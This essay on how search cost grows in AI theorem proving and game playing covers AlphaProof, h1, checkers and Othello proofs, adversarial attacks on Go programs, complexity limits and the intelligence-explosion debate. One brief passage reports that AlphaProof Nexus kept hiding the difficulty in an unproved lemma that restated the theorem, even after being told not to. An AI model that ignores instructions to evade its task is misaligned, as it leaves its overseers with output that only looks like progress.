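Predicting existing code is easier in one respect than writing it, because the test gives the model the correct preceding text at every token. A model working on a new problem has to continue from its own earlier choices, including its mistakes. Most tokens in a program are also routine, so an average over all tokens may be a poor measure of how well the model makes the few decisions that determine whether the program works.

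In another respect, the loss makes the task look harder than it is, because it counts harmless choices as errors. If a programmer could equally well have used any of four names for a variable, even an ideal model would give the actual name a probability of only 1/4, which is a loss of 1.39. But a search for working code could use any of the four names. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

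The increase in solvable length therefore depends on which part of the loss falls. Suppose the loss is 0.5 per token and falls by 0.156. If all of the loss came from real errors, the solvable length would increase by 45%. If 0.3 of the loss came from harmless choices and stayed the same, the loss from real errors would fall from 0.2 to 0.044, and the solvable length would be 4.5 times as great. If the model had only become better at predicting which variable names programmers choose, the solvable length would not change.

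## Do the savings carry over from games to mathematical proof?

A program can search for proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean, where people write theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The program starts from the statement it has to prove and applies steps, known as tactics, until nothing is left to prove. As in Go, a policy and a value network can guide the search, with the policy suggesting tactics and the value network estimating how much work is left. Unlike games, proof search has an unlimited number of possible moves, and the program can often split a theorem into parts and prove each one separately.

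### A tree of goals

A state in proof search is a list of open goals, each with the assumptions available for proving it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of proving that every natural number is even or odd. A proof by induction splits this into two goals: that 0 is even or odd, and that if n is even or odd, so is n + 1. The program can choose any tactic for a goal, but it must then prove every goal that the tactic leaves. *LeanTree* (2025) describes this structure as an AND-OR tree, with a choice of tactic at each OR node and a set of goals to prove at each AND node.

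Proof search has the same structure as the win-or-lose games in the section on alpha-beta. A proof contains one tactic for each goal and all the goals that follow from it, just as a winning strategy contains one move at each of the player's turns and every reply by the opponent. But a chess program can establish that a move loses by searching a finite number of continuations. A proof program can't show that a goal has no proof by trying tactics, because a tactic can contain any formula. It can rule out a goal for certain only by proving it false.

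The d/π bound from the previous section does not depend on the number of available moves, so the unlimited number of tactics matters less than it might seem.

Splitting goals can greatly reduce the search. If a proof has 20 steps and the effective branching factor is 3, a search for the whole sequence examines about 3.5 billion possibilities. If the program can divide the proof into two independent halves of ten steps, it examines only about 118,000. An even split halves the exponent, as perfect move ordering does in alpha-beta, and further splits reduce it again.

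But some goals can't be separated. To prove that a ≤ c, a program might look for a number b such that a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Both goals must use the same b, so the program has to work on them together until it has chosen b. An uneven split also saves little, because most of the search still goes into the longer part.

Aggressive pruning is safer in Lean than in chess. A selective chess program that overlooks a reply may play a losing move, but a prover that discards the right tactic only risks missing the proof, because Lean will reject any invalid proof the prover finds instead. This guarantee requires the full check. Kripner and Straka (2026) found in *NanoProof* that the interface between their program and Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked every result as standalone Lean code. The formal statement must also match the intended theorem. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues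 (2026) obtained a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because the formal version left out a hypothesis.

### How AlphaProof searches

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Its network takes the current goals as input and proposes a limited number of tactics. Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards any that fail. The search can return to the same state later and sample more tactics, so it can still find the right one if the first batch left it out.

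The network also estimates how many steps remain on the longest branch of the proof. A rule similar to AlphaZero's PUCT uses this estimate to choose where to search next. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search starts with the one that looks hardest. Suppose one goal has a 90% chance of success, another has a 10% chance, and each takes 100 positions to search. If the program stops after a failure, it searches 110 positions on average when it starts with the harder goal and 190 when it starts with the easier one. Alpha-beta saves work for the same reason when it tries the most likely refutation first.

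Kripner and Straka built an open-source prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search. They added a form of exact pruning that discards a tactic if it leads back to a goal already on the same path, since any proof found that way could have started from the earlier occurrence. In one representative run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. Their prover solved 50.8% of the problems on a standard test of competition mathematics, with up to 16 attempts at each. Training it took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

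According to Chen and Jiang, DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model produced from about a million ordinary problems. Training took tens of thousands of TPU-days. For a very hard problem, the system also generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them. Some of the computation therefore goes to improving the policy for that problem, which makes each step of the right proof more probable and slows the growth of the search.

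At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand.

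### From tree search to long reasoning

Some later systems keep an explicit search tree. *Aristotle* (2025), for example, describes an Olympiad-level prover that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function. Others give a general language model access to Lean. In the h1 system of Moalla and colleagues, no formula determines which goal to attempt next. The model edits a proof file, receives Lean's error messages after each edit, and can search a library of known theorems. After a limited number of turns, a language model summarises the progress and failures, and work continues from the current file.

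This approach has overtaken AlphaProof on some tests. AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 research-level statements with known solutions. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved as many in h1 with a limit of about $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that can call on AlphaProof. The language models are also newer, and the costs exclude their training, so these results don't show that tree search is inefficient.

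Comparisons that use the same language model are more informative. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The full version keeps a population of partial proofs, ranks them, and uses a formula related to PUCT to select which to develop. It solved nine problems for a few hundred dollars each. A basic version, which only alternates between writing and checking proofs, solved the same nine but cost more on the harder ones. The researchers chose these nine because the full version had solved them, so the test could not reveal problems that only the basic version can solve.

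Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six of the Erdős problems. On five of them, single attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time and cost an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full Nexus system. On the sixth, Nexus found a proof, but all 16 attempts with h1 ended when Lean timed out.

Systems like h1 still search, but they do it in text and in successive versions of a file. The model tries an approach, runs into an error and goes back. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours or 1,123 rounds of summarising, and the longest proof had 7,124 lines.

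They also benefit from keeping the parts that work. Suppose a proof has ten parts and the model gets each one right half the time. If it rewrites the whole proof after every failure, it needs 1,024 attempts on average. If Lean can confirm each part separately, it needs an average of 20 attempts at individual parts. AxProverBase, another simple system, writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 university competition problems, compared with 69 for h1. Some of the difference came from avoidable mistakes, since an invalid library import caused 42% of AxProverBase's failed checks.

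Better guidance can also be cheaper than more search. On the same 100 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 at $20.63 each when set to reason briefly. When it reasoned at greater length before each action, it solved 99 at $5.34 each and needed far fewer checks.

### What more computation buys

OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the computation used to answer. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Each equal step to the right multiplies the computation, so a straight line means that equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more computation.

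Results for h1 fit this description. On the 100 research-level statements, raising the limit from $25 to $150 per problem increased the number that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 66 to 73. If solving seven more required another sixfold increase, the limit would have to be $900 per problem.

An exponential search would produce such a line. If finding a proof of d steps takes B^d units of computation and the test contains equally many proofs of each length, multiplying the budget by B lets the program find proofs one step longer, which adds the same number of solved problems each time. But a straight line does not establish that the computation grows exponentially with length, because growth of only d³ can also produce one. Suppose the test has as many proofs of 10 to 20 steps as of 20 to 40, and so on for each doubling. Multiplying the budget by eight then doubles the reachable length and always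 adds the same number of solved problems. The slope of the line depends on the problems in the test as well as on the program.

Comparing two methods on the same test tells us more, because savings that grow with difficulty are evidence of a lower exponential base, as they were for Stockfish. Moalla and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with and without the summaries between rounds on 672 university competition problems. The table gives the estimated average cost per problem, including failures.

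| Problems solved | With summaries | Without summaries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | $0.40 | $0.57 | 1.4 |
| 75.6% | $0.46 | $0.78 | 1.7 |
| 82.4% | $0.69 | $1.96 | 2.8 |
| 89.0% | $1.08 | not reached | – |

The advantage doubles over this range, but the percentage of problems solved does not measure proof length. The advantage may also have grown because the version without summaries stopped benefiting from extra spending.

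Replies to Ord question what the exponential cost means in practice. *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. If the larger task would also take a person ten times as long, an AI that costs ten times as much to run is as competitive as before. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* suggests that poor returns matter less when the goal is to cross a threshold. A $100,000 query would be a bad way to gain a few points on a test but could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem.

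### How success falls with length

According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord has also proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length h has a 2^(−t/h) chance of succeeding on a task of length t, and needs 2^(t/h) complete attempts on average. The number of attempts grows exponentially with length, as it does for a policy with a fixed error per move. The thread also reports Ord's suggestion that the dollar cost of agents may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

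*ProofGap* (2026) offers a way to test the assumption of a constant failure rate in mathematics. It divides the solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 gaps for a prover to fill, an average of 8.7 per exercise. The best of three provers filled 26.6% of the gaps on the first try but proved only 2.2% of the complete theorems. If every theorem had 8.7 gaps and the prover had an independent 26.6% chance of filling each one, it would have proved about one theorem in 100,000.

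Success therefore falls with length, but much less steeply than a constant failure rate implies. The difficulty is probably concentrated in some exercises, while others have few gaps or only easy ones. Repeated attempts also suggest this. If eight tries had been independent, the prover should have filled 92% of the gaps, but it filled only 35.4%. It failed on many of the same gaps every time, so the computation needed for a long proof may depend more on its few hardest steps than on the total number.

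*RLMEval* (2025) and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also find that success rates tend to be lower for longer proofs. These correlations can't be converted directly into the base of an exponential, because a long proof may consist mostly of routine steps, and a program's own proof may be much longer than necessary. One model in the second study wrote an incorrect proof of 2,045 lines.

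A proof's length can also overstate the work needed to find it, because lemmas can be reused. Suppose a theorem uses one lemma twice, that lemma uses another twice, and so on for 20 levels. Written out in full, the proof contains about a million copies of the last lemma, but a program that saves its results has to prove only 20 lemmas. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) shows that provers without such a hierarchy of lemmas can need exponentially more training examples. In chess, reusing results for positions reached by different move orders saves far less.

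A program still has to find useful lemmas. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts, AlphaProof Nexus often moved the main difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't prevent it. Such a split doesn't reduce the exponent, because the hardest part is as long as before.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

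In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations that describe the motion of fluids. They proved that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

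OpenAI executives told reporters that this search cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

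Without guidance, a search of 130 billion tokens would cover almost nothing. Even if every token tested a different possibility, the search would cover all the combinations of only about 37 yes-or-no choices. The agents ran on a model more capable than any OpenAI had released, and they could read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the motion stays smooth, while others tried to disprove it. OpenAI collected the most useful findings from different groups and passed them on.

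Nearly 100 agents had spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and had proved that these can break down too. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof, an important intermediate result that acted like one of the clues in the previous section.

People also contributed to the guidance. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been developing an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and had used it to prove that the Euler equations can break down. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two major problems had been solved. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped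 improve its models.

The result shows that strong guidance and a large search can reach a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for about 90 years. We can't tell from this one result how the number of tokens grows with difficulty, because many combinations of base and length give the same total. If a proof of d steps takes B^d tokens, 130 billion tokens could mean 37 steps at a base of 2, about 270 at 1.1, or about 2,570 at 1.01. A fixed saving of k steps would add another unknown.

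Comparing the Navier–Stokes effort with the Euler proof isn't enough to estimate the base of the exponential. The Navier–Stokes effort took up to 176 times as many agent-hours, but nobody knows how much longer or harder the problem was. The agents also had the Euler proof from the start, and OpenAI switched them to a more highly trained version of the model partway through. Estimating the base would require running the same model on many theorems of graded difficulty, with the same starting knowledge and several budgets, and counting the failures as well as the successes.

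## What can pruning and learning not remove?

By 1996, the checkers program Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but its developers needed another 11 years to prove that perfect play ends in a draw. A program can play well by finding good moves in the positions it meets, even if it makes an occasional mistake, but to prove a result it must find a reply to every move the opponent could make, including the bad ones. A good evaluation function or policy reduces the computation needed to find a proof but can't replace the proof, and for some problems every proof of a certain kind is exponentially long.

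### Solving checkers and Othello

Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, point out that people have used the word "solved" loosely. The public considered checkers solved in 1962, when Arthur Samuel's program beat a self-proclaimed master. Chinook solved it for practical purposes by becoming the best player in the world. A provable solution has to account for all of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions.

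Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues solved checkers by working from both ends of the game (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). Starting with a single piece on the board, they calculated the result of every position with up to 10 pieces, 39 trillion in all, and stored the results in a database. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions. The researchers estimated that perfectly ordered alpha-beta would have needed to examine about 10^21 without the database.

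Chinook's evaluations determined the order of the work. The program that managed the proof first treated every position with a score above some threshold as won, and every position with an equally bad score as lost. After completing a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and examined the positions whose results it had assumed. It repeated this until no assumptions remained. The guidance was good but imperfect, as only about a fifth of the 15 million positions the program sent out for searching belonged to the smallest proof the researchers could extract afterwards.

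The opening moves show why a proof has to cover so much. Suppose Black starts with 9–13 (the numbers identify squares). White can reply 22–17, which leads to a proven draw. But White might have a better reply, so the researchers also had to prove that none of the six others wins. Black's six other opening moves needed less work, because one good White reply to each was enough, as in the minimal tree of alpha-beta.

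The researchers also used evaluations to choose which good move to prove. Against the opening 12–16, the White reply 23–19 would have left only one line to examine. But Black was winning after 23–19, according to both human experts and the preliminary analysis, so the researchers chose 24–19 and proved seven lines.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the strategy left by alpha-beta as a small certificate that anyone can check in time proportional to its length. The certificate is small only compared with the full game. Writing out every line of the checkers proof as far as the endgame database would take many tens of terabytes. The researchers stored only the top 10 million positions, and their program recalculates the rest on request.

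Othello is a larger game, with about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it too is a draw. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, excluding mirror images and rotations, and had Edax, a strong Othello program, evaluate each one for at least 10 seconds. Another program used these estimates to select 2,587 positions whose results would prove the draw if the estimates were right. This left out more than 99.9% of the list, but solving the selected positions still required solving 1.5 billion positions from later in the game, each of which took a search of a billion positions on average. At Edax's measured speed, the whole search would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

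Much of this work went into positions where one side already seemed far ahead. A player could safely ignore most of them, but a proof has to cover them because the estimate might be wrong. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluations contain large errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

An Othello game has about 58 moves, with about 10 choices at each, so a search of 1.5 × 10^18 positions has an effective branching factor of about 2.06. This is well below the square root of 10, about 3.16, even though the search was exact. The square-root limit applies only to uniform trees in which no position repeats.

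In both games, the number of positions searched was roughly the total number of positions raised to the power 2/3. Two games are too few to establish a rule, but if the same power held for chess, which Schaeffer and colleagues estimate has 10^40 to 10^50 positions, solving it would require searching between 10^27 and 10^33 of them. The lower figure is more than 600 million times the number searched for Othello.

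### How often do learned players go wrong?

Exact results also let us count a program's mistakes. Researchers have solved every chess endgame with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table totals their results for 20.7 million positions.

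| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Late in training | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Training and search reinforced each other: search cut the number of mistakes by a factor of 12 with the weaker network and by a factor of 67 with the stronger one. Some mistakes remained, even though the positions tested are among the simplest in chess. When each side had a king and a pawn, Leela still failed to keep the win in about one of every 70,000 winning positions after 1,600 simulations.

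A small search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In one position, Leela's network chose a winning pawn move without any search. With 1,600 simulations, Leela chose a king move that only draws, because the network slightly overrated the resulting position. After about 2,700 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela switched back to the pawn move.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish and to some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Both programs can play better than these figures suggest, because the researchers limited them to a rating of 2,850. Some of the errors are still surprising. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came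 in positions where White was attacking the pawn, a capture that human players seldom miss.

More search does little good if the policy directs nearly all of it to the wrong move. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed one losing idea and 7.4% followed the right first move. The winning line includes a sacrifice by the side that is already behind, so nothing looks promising until the search reaches the checkmate. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela missed a win after examining more than a million positions because the result depended on parity (whether a certain count was odd or even), which its network had not learned to judge.

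### Beating superhuman Go programs

The errors in endgames are rare, but an opponent who looks for a program's weaknesses can cause errors often. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained to beat KataGo could do so even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The program is otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save them. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help, and beat several other superhuman programs.

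Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the weakness to its training. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a new Go program from a transformer instead of the usual type of network. They then trained new opponents against each program. The table shows how often an opponent won when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

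| Defence | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the weakness | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three opponents won with variations on the ring, which people find no harder to handle than the original. The programs had learned to defend against the attacks they had seen, but not the general idea behind them. More search helped. One opponent beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Search probably can't correct the problem completely, because the network misjudges most of the positions the search visits in the same way.

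Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore certain kinds of position. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They therefore suggest that a more efficient way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

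KataGo also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo played against an exact solver from winning positions in these puzzles and their solutions, and it kept the win in 90.8% of games. The solver can handle solutions more than 60 moves long because it divides the board into independent regions, analyses each separately and combines the results. As in proof search, splitting the problem saves an exponential amount of work.

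As KataGo's search increased from 100 to 102,400 positions, its success rate with a strong network rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, a short search found a winning move, but a longer search replaced it with a losing one. The network gave winning and losing moves almost the same value, so extra search had little basis for choosing between them.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

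In some games, searching deeper consistently leads to worse decisions, which is called lookahead pathology. Nau (1982) demonstrated this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 0 or 1 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. The player who moves last wins if that square is a 1.

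Nau's evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board, and its accuracy rises steeply towards the end of the game. Yet with 15 moves to go, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time when the choice mattered, while one that looked 13 moves ahead managed only 50.1%, about the same as a coin toss. Looking 14 moves ahead gave perfect play, because the search could then determine the result.

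Search can magnify or reduce evaluation errors, depending on how often neighbouring positions have the same result. Suppose each position has two moves, and the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. Consider a lost position, where both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the opponent has only one winning reply in each, the program misjudges each of these positions 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9). Misjudging either one makes the lost position look won, so the error after a two-ply search is 1 − 0.91², or 17%. If both of the opponent's replies win in each position, the program has to misjudge both replies to get that position wrong, which happens 1% of the time, and the final error is only 2%.

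Nau tested this explanation with a second game that has the same moves but a different way of filling the board. Each move in the game tree adds or subtracts a point, and a final square is a 1 if its total is positive, so positions that share most of their history tend to have similar results. With 14 moves to go, the program chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98.1% of the time when it looked 12 ahead.

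Chess and checkers positions also tend to change gradually, which most researchers consider the main reason why pathology does not occur in real games, according to *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008). Another reason may be that some wins can be recognised before the end of the game, as when a chess program finds a checkmate. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) found that pathology disappeared when the evaluation function could do this. In another paper from the University of Maryland, Nau proved that for evaluation functions with certain properties, pathology occurs in any tree with a high enough constant branching factor (the number of choices at each position).

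Deeper search can also hurt in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the Eight Puzzle.

Monte Carlo tree search, which averages results instead of taking the best or worst, can have the same problem. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports it in a range of artificial games and proves that it can occur even with a perfect evaluation function, in games where every won position has only one winning move. But the proof assumes an extreme amount of exploration. For a search of 1,000 positions, the constant that controls exploration would have to be more than 8,500, compared with about 1 in typical programs.

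### Perfect play on larger boards

Better training might remove the failures described so far. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, places firmer limits on perfect play. It mainly distinguishes problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, from problems that cannot.

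In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n × n board, allowing more pieces on larger boards. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most about 2 × 13^(n²) positions, counting whose turn it is. A program can solve them all in exponential time by working backwards from finished games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that no method is fundamentally better by showing that deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a computer can efficiently translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a question about a chess position. Some of those problems are known to require more than polynomial time, so deciding who wins at chess on an n × n board does too.

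Therefore, no polynomial-time evaluation function can correctly evaluate every position on every size of board. Adding a polynomial-size search doesn't help, because the combination would still run in polynomial time.

The theorem concerns a single program that works for all board sizes. It does not rule out training a separate network for each size, as Jones did in Hex, and spending an exponential amount of computation on training. Complexity theorists expect that perfect networks would still have to grow faster than any polynomial, but this remains unproved. The theorem does rule out producing such networks in polynomial time by training that uses no random numbers, because training followed by play would then be a polynomial-time method for chess.

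For Hex and Othello, the known limit is weaker. A game on an n × n board lasts at most about n² moves, so a program can search it with little memory, though it may need a lot of time. Both games are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nearly all experts believe that such problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

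### Formulas without short proofs

A SAT solver is a program that tries to make a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to hold. If no solution exists, the solver can prove this by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The proof is complete when the solver derives a clause with no statements left.

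In 1985, Armin Haken proved that some simple formulas have no short resolution proof. These formulas describe putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. With 20 holes, the formula has 420 yes-or-no variables and 4,221 clauses. A person can see at once that there are too many pigeons, but every resolution proof that the formula cannot be satisfied has at least c^n steps, where c is a constant greater than 1.

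The standard type of solver tries values for the variables and uses resolution to derive a new clause each time it reaches a contradiction, so its work on an unsolvable formula amounts to a resolution proof. A better policy for choosing the next variable can shorten this proof, but only to the length of the shortest one that exists. If that proof has an exponential number of steps, d, then the d/π bound for Levin tree search is exponential even when the policy gives the proof a probability of 1.

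Even where a short proof exists, finding it may be hard. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof that is at most polynomially longer than the shortest. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. P would then equal NP, which most experts think is false. If a fast policy always gave some short proof a probability that shrank only polynomially with the proof's length, Levin tree search would find that proof in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, every fast policy fails to do this for some formulas that have short proofs.

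### Easy cases, new proof systems and approximate answers

These theorems do not rule out good performance on most problems people want to solve. SAT solvers handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables because those formulas have structure that the hardest cases lack. The chess theorem applies to positions constructed to be difficult on ever larger boards, and it sets no limit for the ordinary 8 × 8 board. It also does not explain why the Go programs lost, since amateurs understand the positions in which those programs go wrong. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader version of this argument against claims that complexity theory limits AI.

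A program can also change the kind of proof it looks for. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole formulas have proofs of polynomial length if the solver may define new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. A system that can add inequalities also has short proofs of these formulas, because it can in effect count the pigeons and the holes. No choice of branching variable can produce such short proofs within resolution. But nobody knows of a system with short proofs for every unsolvable formula, and most experts doubt that one exists.

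Another option is to accept an answer that is close to the best. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. Finding the smallest number of guards is NP-hard. A quick method is to pick any unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. Any solution needs at least one guard for each corridor picked, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum.

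If the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is true, such guarantees are the best possible for many problems. A unique game is the problem of choosing a colour for each point in a network. Every link between two points has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%, and that the same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

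OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Earlier results had shown that the conjecture implies it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution to the museum problem within 1.99 times the minimum. They had also shown a limit for dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no learned program that runs in polynomial time can guarantee these slightly better results on every network, although it may do much better on the networks that occur in practice.

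NP-hardness does not determine how fast the running time has to grow. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for approximately solving unique games in which almost all the rules can hold at once. Its running time is exponential only in a small power of n, the number of points. With a budget of a billion steps, a method that takes 2^n steps can solve problems up to a size of about 30, while one that takes 2^√n steps can reach about 900. Squaring the budget quadruples the size the second method can solve.

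## Does exponential search cost limit an intelligence explosion?

An AI can design a better AI without finding the best possible design, so the limits on perfect play and guaranteed answers do not determine how fast machines could improve one another. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would be better designers still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics reply that if a slightly harder problem takes many times as much computation, successive generations of machines will improve by less and less.

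### Chess as a model of AI design

Edward Felten made this argument in January 2018 in a post for Princeton CITP. While chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line, computing power grew by about 60% a year, and the algorithms also improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if machine design worked the same way, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence brought only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If I is the intelligence of the best machine, this gives

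dI/dt = log I.

Since log I changes slowly, intelligence I is roughly T log T after a long time T. Going from 1,000 units of time to 2,000 then multiplies intelligence by about 2.2, slightly more than the doubling that linear growth would give. Felten claimed it was very plausible that AI design works like this, though he did not claim to have proved it, and he held that believers in an explosion had to show otherwise. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also argues that these believers' growth assumptions lack support.

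The equation assumes that ability rises with the logarithm of the resources behind it, as it appears to in chess. It also assumes that a given level of design ability adds a fixed amount to I each year, which chess does not support. Computer designers, whose own intelligence hardly changed, improved their machines by a fairly steady percentage each year. If design ability instead determines that percentage, the equation becomes dI/dt = I log I. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that I then grows as the exponential of an exponential, though it never reaches infinity in a finite time.

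Hardware progress does not prove this second equation either, because chip companies spent exponentially more on research to keep up the pace of improvement. But the same logarithmic returns can lead to nearly linear growth or to an explosion, depending on how design ability turns into better machines.

### Is chess progress linear or exponential?

Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is exponential progress. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* by comparing Elo with "ExpElo", the exponential of the Elo rating. Both scales give the same predictions, Elo from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio. A gain of 50 Elo points a year, the historical rate for computers, equals about 33% a year in ExpElo.

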